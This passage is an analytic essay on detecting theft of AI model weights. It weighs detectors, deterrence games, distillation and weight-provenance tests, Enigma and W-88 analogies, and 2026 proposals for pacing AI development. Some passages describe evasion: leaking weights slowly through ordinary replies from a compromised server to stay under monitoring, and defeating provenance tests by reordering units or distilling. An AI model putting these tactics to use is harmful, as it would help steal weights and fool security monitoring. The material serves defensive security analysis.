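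Some protections also take so long to put in place that starting after an alarm would be too late. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to move from security that stops criminal groups to security that stops the most capable states. By then, a developer may have trained another model or two under the old protections.

Standing policies also change the detector's value for other decisions. Suppose all leaks are fast without an outbound cap, and every alarm comes just after the last piece has left. The detector is then worth $7 million a year for the emergency programme. A cap that halved the chance of theft to 5% would reduce that value to zero if the alarms still came late. But if the cap also slowed leaks enough for every alarm to come in time, the detector would be worth $6.5 million a year. A developer that installs a cap therefore shouldn't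 assume it can cancel its monitoring.

### The German navy's precautions

In the Second World War, the German armed forces had to decide how to respond to inconclusive signs that their secrets were leaking. They encrypted radio messages with a machine called Enigma, which scrambled letters using a set of rotating wheels, called rotors, and a board of plugs.

In Poland in 1939, the Germans captured decrypted messages and other evidence that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history of the case, recounts that German investigators never found out how. The Germans still changed the way operators sent each message's settings and raised the number of plug connections from six pairs to ten.

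*The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) reports that the navy's evaluation found no problems. By then Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had been reading the main U-boat cipher for months. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, grew suspicious as their results declined. German intelligence assured him that Enigma was unbreakable, but he still insisted on better security.

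On 1 February 1942, U-boats in the Atlantic and Mediterranean began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, explains that this was only part of the reason Bletchley Park could no longer read their messages. The U-boats also got a separate cipher, and a new edition of the codebook for weather reports deprived the British of the likely wording they needed to test settings. Bletchley Park could not read the messages again until 13 December. After that, decrypted messages probably helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of Allied shipping in two months, which gives some idea of how much the German navy had gained from the interruption.

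The precaution had weaknesses. The British had worked out the new rotor's wiring in December 1941, before the machine entered service, which Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* attributes to German security blunders. At one setting the machine behaved like the old three-rotor model, and U-boats used that setting for their weather reports. Once sailors from a British ship had seized the new weather codebook from a sinking U-boat, the British could test 60 rotor arrangements in about 17 hours, instead of the 18 days they would have needed if the Germans had used the fourth rotor fully.

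In August 1943 the German navy received a much more direct warning from a source in the US Navy Department, who reported that the Allies were reading all operational orders to U-boats. According to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014), the navy's security analysts ruled out that the Allies were reading the messages continuously, but accepted that they might have captured some settings from a sunken U-boat. The analysts ordered crews to alter the settings with a secret keyword. This was a reasonable precaution against captured settings, but the Allies were also finding settings with codebreaking machines. From September they generally broke the U-boat cipher within 24 hours.

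The analysts mistakenly treated codebreaking as practically impossible. Someone who starts with a probability near zero will still have one near zero after a strong warning, and will tend to choose precautions against whatever explanation they already believe, as the navy did. Meyer nevertheless concludes that the "somewhat blind" changes to Enigma made the codebreakers' work much harder.

The Allies had a similar problem with one of their own naval ciphers. According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, they suspected that the Germans were reading it but found this difficult to prove. They proved it in May 1943 and introduced a replacement on 10 June.

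Both navies could benefit from changing a cipher even late, because they had new messages to protect every day. A model's weights are a single secret, so if a developer waits for proof of theft before tightening safeguards, it may be able to protect only its next model.

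## Reassessing rivals and the pace of development

A developer that suspects theft has to consider who might hold the copy, because a rival with stolen weights could be much closer in capability than anyone thought. The suspicion often starts when a competing company releases a surprisingly good model and the developer's staff wonder whether it is their own.

A rival can make a sudden leap through its own research, distillation or stolen weights. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that this rival took its weights in the past year, half of the 10% in the running example. With the weights, the rival would have a 60% chance of making such a leap. Without them, it would have a 30% chance if it had been distilling the developer's models, which the developer thinks is 60% likely, and a 15% chance if it had not. With these invented figures, the leap raises the probability of theft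 by this rival from 5% to about 12%.

Proof of distillation would lower the probability that the rival has the weights only from 12% to just under 10%, because the rival may have both distilled the model and stolen its weights. Proof that the rival had distilled nothing would raise the probability to 17%. An earlier alarm from the example detector would matter more. If this rival is behind half of all thefts and the detector catches its thefts as often as anyone else's, the probability would be about 24% after the alarm alone and 43% after both the alarm and the leap.

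### Telling a copy from an imitation

Timing can rule out distillation. A distiller has to query a model, so it can't imitate one that the developer has trained but not yet released to anyone. If a rival's product matches such a model, the likely explanations are good research, stolen research secrets or stolen weights. The size of the rival's leap is weaker evidence. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the best American models but can't make them equal, so a rival that fully catches up has probably done something else as well.

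Developers can look for distillation in their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns against Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with that company's published product plans.

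Weight theft leaves no such trail in customer records. If the rival publishes its weights, however, researchers can compare them directly with the developer's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that training starts from random numbers, so the 500th unit in a layer of one model should resemble the 500th unit in a separately trained model only by chance. The test shuffles the order of the units in one model many times and measures how closely each shuffled version resembles the suspect. If the two models were trained separately, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the unshuffled model will match the suspect more closely than all of 99 shuffled versions do. The researchers tried the test on 210 pairs of openly available models and identified every related pair.

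A thief could defeat the test by reordering the units, which does not affect a model's answers. The researchers developed another version that first pairs up units that respond alike to the same text. This version no longer gives an exact probability, but it still works if someone has changed the architecture, and it can show that only certain layers of a model came from another.

A distilled model's weights should appear unrelated to the original's, because its training started from new random numbers. A match is therefore strong evidence that someone copied the weights. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence against theft, because a thief can distil too. The thief can run the stolen copy on its own computers, train a new model on the answers and release only the new one. The new model's weights won't match the original's, and the developer's records won't contain any suspicious queries.

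Companies often keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can compare only the models' replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a suspect model chose the same next words as the original more often than unrelated models did. Among more than 600 fairly small models, they detected 80% to 90% of those derived from another model, and 90% to 95% of their positive results were correct.

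The share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the tested models were derived from the original. Suppose half were, the test caught 85% of them, and 90% of its positive results were correct. The false-alarm rate would then be about 9% and the likelihood ratio 9. For a suspect with only a 1% prior chance of being derived, a positive result would raise the probability to about 8%. A distilled model also tends to answer like the original, so even a correct positive result may not mean anyone copied the weights.

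Secret training data can provide better evidence. In 2024 the Chinese team behind MiniCPM found that Llama3-V, a model released by a small group that included Stanford students, could read ancient characters on bamboo strips held at Tsinghua University. It also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The team had scanned and labelled those characters itself and had never published the data. Members of the group apologised and withdrew their model. MiniCPM's weights were public, so this was uncredited reuse, not a break-in, but the same reasoning would apply to stolen weights.

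Other comparisons end in dispute. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied that it had built its model by further training another company's model. Anyone could check the figures because both sets of weights were openly available, but people still disagreed about what the correlation implied.

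None of these tests applies to a thief who keeps the copy private. A rival could use it to write code and plan experiments, and outsiders would see only better products some months later. An intelligence agency might use it for hacking and release nothing. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China might want to steal weights, algorithms, know-how or chips. These could support cyber operations, help Chinese industry, and weaken American markets and influence. Of these uses, only industrial use is likely to produce a model that the developer can examine.

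### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

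If the agencies are right, a leap by one of these companies is fairly weak evidence of weight theft, because the company had an easier way to make it.

But the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that the companies depend on distillation. A company could collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Distillation is also common. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own largest models to make cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash.

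Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 first appeared in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list therefore does not reliably show how much any American model contributed to a Chinese one, though the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

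Anthropic worries about the opposite mistake. It argues that people who don't know about the distillation take the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that American export controls on advanced chips have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too.

The warning about misreading progress is sound. It is harder to judge whether distillation explains most of the progress, partly because Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. By Anthropic's own count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, whose R1 model prompted much of the debate about export controls, accounted for about 150,000. DeepSeek may have taken more from other developers.

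An undetected weight theft could cause the same mistake. A government that mistook a stolen model for a rival's own work might abandon chip controls that were working, when the real problem was a compromised server.

### Estimates of the gap

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months. The American advantage in computing power is much larger, about nine to one, which Parrack considers a lead of several years. Anthropic's estimate of what distillation can achieve also implies a gap of a few months.

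According to The Decoder, Anthropic projects that the United States would have a much wider lead, of 12 to 24 months, if it closed loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracked down on distillation. If both of Anthropic's estimates are right, the United States is losing most of its potential lead without anyone having to steal weights.

Anyone who measures the gap in months also assumes that both countries want the same thing. Lohn thinks they are in different races, with American companies trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost. How far a competitor trails in that race may be a poor measure of how well it is doing in its own.

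In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) recommend that people deciding on the pace of development ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes.

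Suppose China is six months behind, both countries normally progress at the same rate, and American companies work at half speed for a year. If Chinese progress is entirely homegrown, China catches up by the end of the year. If it depends entirely on American models, China slows down too and stays six months behind. If half of it depends on them, the gap narrows to three months. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates how the source of a rival's progress can matter more than the size of the gap.

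### The W-88 inquiry

American officials faced a similar question in the 1990s, when they debated whether the smaller, lighter warheads China tested between 1992 and 1996 relied on stolen secrets. In 1995 someone approached the CIA with a secret Chinese document that contained design information on the W-88, the compact American warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. According to the 1999 report of a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, the CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person. Analysts nevertheless concluded that the design information was real.

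Official reports then disagreed about how much China had gained. The Cox committee said that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own". The intelligence agencies were more cautious in their damage assessment of April 1999. They found that espionage had given China at least basic design information on several warheads and had probably accelerated its weapons programme. They did not know whether China had acquired any blueprints, and they thought it had more likely used the information to guide its own work than to copy a warhead.

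The agencies also listed other sources of China's progress, including contact with foreign scientists, conferences, press leaks, declassified documents and Chinese research. They wrote that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined." In June a presidential advisory board chaired by the former senator Warren Rudman complained that people in the debate were treating possible damage as probable disaster.

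Nobody established where the leak came from either. An Energy Department inquiry directed the FBI towards the Los Alamos laboratory and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows later criticised the inquiry for narrowing the search too soon, and the FBI for accepting its conclusions. The government never charged Lee with giving China the W-88 design, but it charged him with 59 counts of mishandling other nuclear data and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count.

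Better security at the laboratories made sense whichever report was right, and in 1999 Congress created a new agency to run the weapons programme without waiting for an answer. Officials had to know who had committed the theft before they could prosecute anyone for it, and to forecast China's arsenal they had to know how much of the design China had and how well it could use it, which they understood least.

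In one respect, weight theft would be easier to assess than the theft of warhead design information. Engineers need skill and time to turn partial design information into a warhead, whereas a complete copy of the weights works as well as the original. A developer that knew a rival had a complete copy would know roughly what the rival could now do.

### What a theft implies for pace

Suppose a developer or its government now thinks a rival probably has the weights. Slowing down makes sense if the thief can steal again, because each new model would also strengthen the rival. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) makes this argument for the United States as a whole. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

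Parrack adds that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. They may need a lot of time, because Parrack does not think they are on course to withstand attacks by a state without help. A developer that cuts corners to protect a lead it has already lost also takes risks with no benefit.

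Speeding up makes more sense if the theft happened once and the developer has closed the route the thief used. The stolen model would soon be out of date, and the developer's next one could restore the lead. The rival might also use the copy to speed up its own research, and the developer would then have to move faster to stay ahead.

A theft may also not justify changing the pace of development. Running a stolen model takes chips, and Parrack calculates that even with equally good models, the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI as China. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the United States would lose a few months' lead after a theft but keep its larger advantage. This reassurance applies to competition between countries,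 not to a terrorist group with a copy of the model.

The probability of theft therefore can't settle the pace by itself. Take the case in which the weights are gone, and let q be the probability that the thief can return. Slowing down gains G if the thief can return and loses L if it can't. It is worthwhile only if:

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If q is too low, even proof of theft would not justify slowing down. If the two sides are about equal, a theft gives the developer no reason to speed up or slow down, so an alarm should not change its pace. The detector is then worth nothing for this decision, and the developer would do better to spend the money finding out whether the thief still has access.

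The same problem arises if managers disagree about what a theft would imply. Whether they already wanted to slow development down or speed it up, they will treat the alarm as a reason to do so. The company can avoid this only by deciding beforehand which facts would make it slow down.

A company that slows down alone also has to consider its domestic competitors. If their security is no better, the thief can steal the next model from one of them instead, and the slower company will have given up sales without protecting anyone.

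### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 were about slowing AI development, mainly for reasons other than theft. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories feared that AI capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They did not mention theft, but they gave developing "security measures" as one reason society may need the option to buy time. They also noted that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

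In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that coordinated pacing would allow more safety work without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the answer to worries about China: there are other ways to slow China down, and the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

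Amodei's November proposals would require companies to assess risks, including security risks, each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that thieves can steal an internal model as easily as a released one. Amodei would also let the government block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

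Regulators could give an inconclusive alarm a clear purpose by deciding in advance that a suspected theft would delay the developer's next model until the developer's security passed an inspection. Everyone would then know whether an alarm should speed up or slow down development, and regulators could set how probable a theft must be to trigger the delay.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement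 with China.

If negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. That requires a good estimate of how close China is. If China had secretly stolen the latest American weights, the US government might still believe it was a few months ahead and slow down so much that it lost.

### Race models and knowledge of rivals

Lifland's fallback assumes that knowing more about a rival helps. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster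 that harms everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e equals 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the next team:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ / e)

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1 and both teams know it, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the leader were more careful, its rival would have a reason to take more risk and overtake it.

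Teams that know less choose differently. If there are n teams and each knows only its own capability, a team chooses s = c / (ne − e + 1). If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ / (ne), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
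|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains little on average by cutting corners, because this may not change who wins. But once a team knows its own capability, learning the rival's can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the middle row, where a team that knows it has a large lead can be completely safe and still win.

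In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for races in which a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing a win. They call a race more decisive if a small lead helps more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that learning about rivals gives competitors less reason to cut corners if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close.

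An alarm about weight theft suggests that competitors are close, while silence suggests that the leader is still ahead, which should make the leader more careful. But silence from the example detector is too weak as evidence to change most people's view of a race, although an alarm from it easily could.

More knowledge is therefore most likely to make a race dangerous if the competitors really are close, a small lead decides the winner, precautions take a lot of time, and each side would hate to see the other win. It is more likely to help if it reveals a wide gap or corrects a mistaken belief that a rival has caught up. Neither model includes this, but competitors could also use the knowledge to check that both sides are keeping to an agreement. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such agreements.

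Both models also fix each side's capability before the race begins. A theft changes a rival's capability during the race, and the thief knows about it before the victim does. If the developer keeps its alarm secret, the thief may not realise it is under suspicion, which affects what it does next. If the alarm becomes public, the developer's domestic competitors also learn that a foreign rival may have caught up, and they may cut their precautions in response.

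## How attackers and staff respond to the detector

A thief who knows about the monitoring can leak the weights more slowly, look for an unwatched route or decide not to steal at all. The example detector's estimated value of $23 million a year doesn't account for these responses, because it assumes a 10% chance of theft whether or not the developer buys the detector. In *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) call this approach to planning security spending incomplete, since hackers change their strategies in response to what a firm does. Good's theorem covers a lone decision-maker, so it doesn't rule out that a detector could make matters worse when thieves respond to it.

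### A game between a firm and an intruder

*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models intrusion as a game between a firm and an intruder. The intruder gains μ by breaking in and faces a penalty if caught. The firm can find out whether there was an intrusion only by investigating, which costs c. An investigation uncovers a real intrusion with probability α, and the firm then recovers a fraction φ of the damage d.

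Suppose an investigation costs $200 million and always uncovers a theft, and the firm then recovers half of the $2,000 million in damage. These invented sums are the same as for the emergency programme, but here the investigation also exposes the thief. Suppose also that there is only one potential thief, who steals whenever they expect to gain from it.

Without a detector, investigating is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 20%, the same action threshold as before. If thefts were more common than that, the firm would investigate every year and the thief would stop. If they were rarer, the firm would never investigate and the thief would steal every year. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a 20% chance of theft, with the firm investigating just often enough that stealing gains the thief nothing on average:

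probability of theft = c / (α × φ × d)

probability of investigation = μ / (α × penalty)

The effect of the example detector, which has a 40% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, depends on the thief. A cautious thief, who would gain 30% of the penalty, stays away if the chance of being caught is above 30%. The firm can reach 30% by investigating three alarms in four, since 75% of 40% is 30%. It is willing to investigate if an alarm raises the probability of theft to at least 20%, which requires a prior probability of only 3%. The theft rate therefore falls to 3%.

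A bold thief's gain would equal 60% of the penalty. Investigating every alarm would catch only 40% of thefts, too few to deter such a thief, so the firm must also investigate some years without an alarm. But the absence of an alarm makes theft less likely, and the firm will investigate such a year only if the probability of theft is still 20%. That requires a prior probability of 28%, so thefts become more common than they were without the detector.

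| | Cautious thief, no detector | Cautious thief, detector | Bold thief, no detector | Bold thief, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 20% | 3% | 20% | 28% |
| Years with an investigation | 30% | 4.5% | 60% | 43% |
| Share of thefts uncovered | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Expected yearly loss | $400 million | $61 million | $400 million | $484 million |

The 3% and 28% are the testing and test-treatment thresholds from the earlier calculation. Here the thief's own choices push the probability of theft to one or the other. (The 2002 paper assumes a detection rate of at least 50%, but the algebra needs only a detection rate above the false-alarm rate.)

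In other cases the detector makes no difference. If investigating costs more than it recovers even after an alarm, the firm never investigates. Investigations may also be so cheap that the firm investigates whether or not the alarm sounds, while the thief has so much to gain that they steal anyway.

### Deterrence and the detector's settings

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) found that a detector has a positive value only if its detection rate is above a threshold set by the hacker's benefits and costs. A detector with a positive value deters hacking, while one with a negative value sustains it. In both cases the firm targets its investigations better but uncovers the same share of intrusions, as in the table. The positive value therefore comes from the deterrence that better detection makes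 possible, not from better detection itself. A firm that chooses the best settings for the hackers it faces never loses by having the detector.

In the example, the detector saves $339 million a year against the cautious thief. Better-aimed investigations would save $56 million if the chance of theft stayed at 20%, so most of the saving comes from deterrence.

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) shows that in a simpler version of the game, the critical value is the hacker's gain divided by the penalty. The best setting makes the detection rate equal to this value. For the bold thief, the firm should raise the detection rate from 40% to 60%, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19% on the type of error curve used in the paper. The chance of theft would fall to about 7%, and the expected loss to $145 million.

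This change would not have been worthwhile under the earlier calculation, which fixed the prior at 10%. Greater sensitivity then had to add 2.25 points of detection for every point of false alarms, and here it adds about 1.4. This illustrates a finding in *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) that firms often make their detectors too sensitive or not sensitive enough when they treat the chance of fraud as fixed.

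However, the game requires estimates of the thief's gains and penalties, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede are difficult to make. They think the probability of fraud is easier to estimate, though for weight theft it is still hard. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* argues that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings. A developer could do this by estimating the chance of theft separately with and without the detector. In the 2008 comparison, decision analysis caught up with the game over time if the firm learned from the attacks it observed, but a developer that has never observed a weight theft can't learn this way.

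### When there is nothing left to recover

The 2002 model assumes that the firm investigates to recover part of the damage, which fits stolen weights badly because nobody can take back a finished copy. If the firm could recover only 5% of the $2,000 million in damage, an investigation would cost $200 million and save $100 million, so it would lose money even if the theft were certain. A thief who knew this would expect no investigation and would steal at every opportunity, so the detector would be worth nothing.

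The detector regains its value if the alarm comes in time to interrupt the theft, because much of the damage can still be avoided. The detector can also inform other decisions. Suppose that finding out how the thief got in would save $400 million by protecting the next model. Investigating after a theft would then be worth $500 million in total, so the firm would have a reason to investigate. In the game, the chance of theft would be 40% without the detector and about 8% with it, if the thief were cautious.

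Deterrence depends on punishing whoever is caught. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, say that the value of any security control depends critically on the legal penalties behind it. An employee who sells weights risks prison, but a government hacker working from their own country may face no penalty.

A state that expects no penalty will steal whenever it can. The detector then does not change the chance of theft, which depends only on the state's ability and interest. In this case the calculation for a lone decision-maker is correct, and with a 10% prior the detector is again worth $23 million a year.

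The thieves who are hardest to deter may also be the most able to get in. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's security scale, which is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some developers have promised to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security.

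A state may still need help from someone who does fear punishment. If it has to recruit an employee, monitoring access logs makes the employee's part riskier and probably raises the price they would demand. The higher price may not stop a rich intelligence service, but the added risk could make recruitment slower and more likely to fail.

### Retaliating against a state

Governments can also create a penalty by retaliating. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who wants to punish the right attacker but is worse off if it punishes the wrong one. In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it, as long as the defender can still identify the attacker just as well.

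Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In one example, a suspicious signal appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there has been no attack. The defender retaliates only if at least 50% sure that an attack occurred, and the attacker's gain is a third of the punishment. Under these conditions, the attacker strikes 25% of the time. If the defender learns to recognise code that proves guilt but appears in only a quarter of attacks, the attacker strikes 33% of the time. This is because a suspicious signal without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender retaliates against it less often.

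The same thing could happen with stolen weights. If a developer could sometimes prove theft by matching a rival's published weights to its own, officials might start to dismiss any alarm without a match, which would benefit a rival that kept its copy private.

Deterrence is even harder when there are several suspects. When one country attacks more often, the defender suspects the others less, so they can attack more safely. They can also imitate the country that attacks most. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An alarm from the example detector does not identify the thief, so on its own it would rarely justify retaliation.

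### What a slower theft is worth

Even when monitoring does not deter thieves, it can reduce the harm they do by slowing them down. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers the route described earlier, in which a compromised server hides the weights in ordinary replies. The attacker must send the data out slowly enough to avoid detection until the theft is complete.

As an invented example, suppose that a model stolen on 1 January would do $1,000 million of harm, spread evenly over the year before newer models overtake it. If monitoring makes the theft take three months, the copy is useful for only nine months, and the harm falls by $250 million. With a 10% annual chance of theft, the delay is worth $25 million a year even if the alarm never sounds. It is worth much less if the thief wants the model for a single catastrophic act, and nothing if the thief can use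 an unmonitored route that is just as fast.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also finds that a defence can be worth its cost even if it deters no one. In its game, the defender can invest in discovery and repair, and deterrence is the best policy only if one of the two is cheap enough. At one intermediate set of costs, the defender invests in both and attacking is still worthwhile, but the expected time under compromise falls by about 60%.

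### Silence, fatigue and reluctance to look

A firm may relax its other defences once it has a detector, which is sensible in the 2007 model. In one example, the firewall should be set to stop 55% of illegitimate outsiders if the firm has no detector, but only 49% if it has one. The looser setting blocks fewer legitimate users, and the detector deters the additional outsiders who get through. A developer that copied this policy against a state would loosen its access controls without deterring the state.

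Managers can also take a year without alarms as proof that the weights are safe, and might then drop the cap on outbound traffic. In the earlier example, the cap was worth keeping whatever the detector showed. Dropping it after every year without alarms would cost the developer about $15 million a year on average, or about two-thirds of what the example detector is worth. A developer should decide which precautions are permanent before anyone sees the first year's results.

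Alarm fatigue is more dangerous when thieves respond to it. If staff who are tired of false alarms investigate only a random half of all alarms, the detector loses half its value to a firm whose risk of theft is fixed. But the cautious thief in the game stays away only if the firm investigates at least three alarms in four. If staff investigate 60%, the chance of being caught falls to 24%, even though the detector works as well as before. The thief then does better by stealing every time.

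Managers might also prefer not to know about a theft, because a confirmed theft could frighten customers, trigger reporting duties and get the managers blamed. They can put this off by not investigating an alarm. They could also buy a detector that catches very little and then truthfully announce that they have found no evidence of theft.

Economists have studied a milder form of this problem in audits. Baliga and colleagues note that someone who promises to monitor may later have no incentive to do it. The incentive to monitor for weight theft is even weaker because most of the benefit would go to other people, as with reporting.

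### Information that helps only its owner

*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that information can be valuable to one person and worthless to the community. In its example, everyone will receive 200 units of corn in a good year or 80 in a bad one, and can trade these claims in advance. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their bad-year claims, which only they know to be worthless, and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. The others lose what this person gains. If everyone learned the news together, prices would adjust at once and everyone would keep what they had.

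News can do harm if it arrives too early. Hirshleifer found that people who dislike risk might pay an outsider not to reveal it before they had traded. Insurance against weight theft would have the same problem. A fair premium to cover a $500 million loss is $50 million at a 10% chance of theft, but $235 million after an alarm. If only the developer knows about the alarm, it can buy cover for $185 million less than the insurer should charge. If insurers see the result before they sell policies, the developer can no longer insure itself against the bad news. It should therefore buy the insurance before the detector's result is known.

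Deterrence can also be useless to society. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu acknowledge that their model leaves out hackers who move on to other firms. If a detector leads a thief to steal an equally good model from a competitor, the detector's owner is better off, but the public isn't, because the thief still gets the same capability.

Information benefits everyone when it changes what people produce. In a second version of Hirshleifer's example, people can invest in extra corn for either a good year or a bad one, and a public forecast leads them all to choose correctly. But someone who secretly knows the year will be good still invests in corn for a bad one, because they can sell claims to that corn before the news lowers their price. Similarly, a developer that kept quiet about an alarm might go on selling long contracts priced as if nobody else had its model. A shared warning would let other people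 protect themselves.

### Deciding on the response in advance

A developer can avoid several of these problems by committing to a response before any alarm sounds. If it commits to investigating every alarm, the cautious thief faces a 40% chance of being caught and never steals. The only remaining alarms are false ones, which occur in 5% of years, so investigations cost an average of $10 million a year, compared with an expected loss of $61 million without the commitment.

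The commitment deters theft even if an investigation would recover nothing, because the thief wants to avoid the penalty. But if it deters all theft, every alarm is false, and staff will soon ask why they are spending $200 million on each one. The commitment therefore has to be hard to break. The developer could put it in a published safety framework that a regulator can enforce, set the money aside, and let the head of security start an investigation without asking the board. Armed forces do something similar when they authorise commanders to respond to certain attacks without seeking approval.

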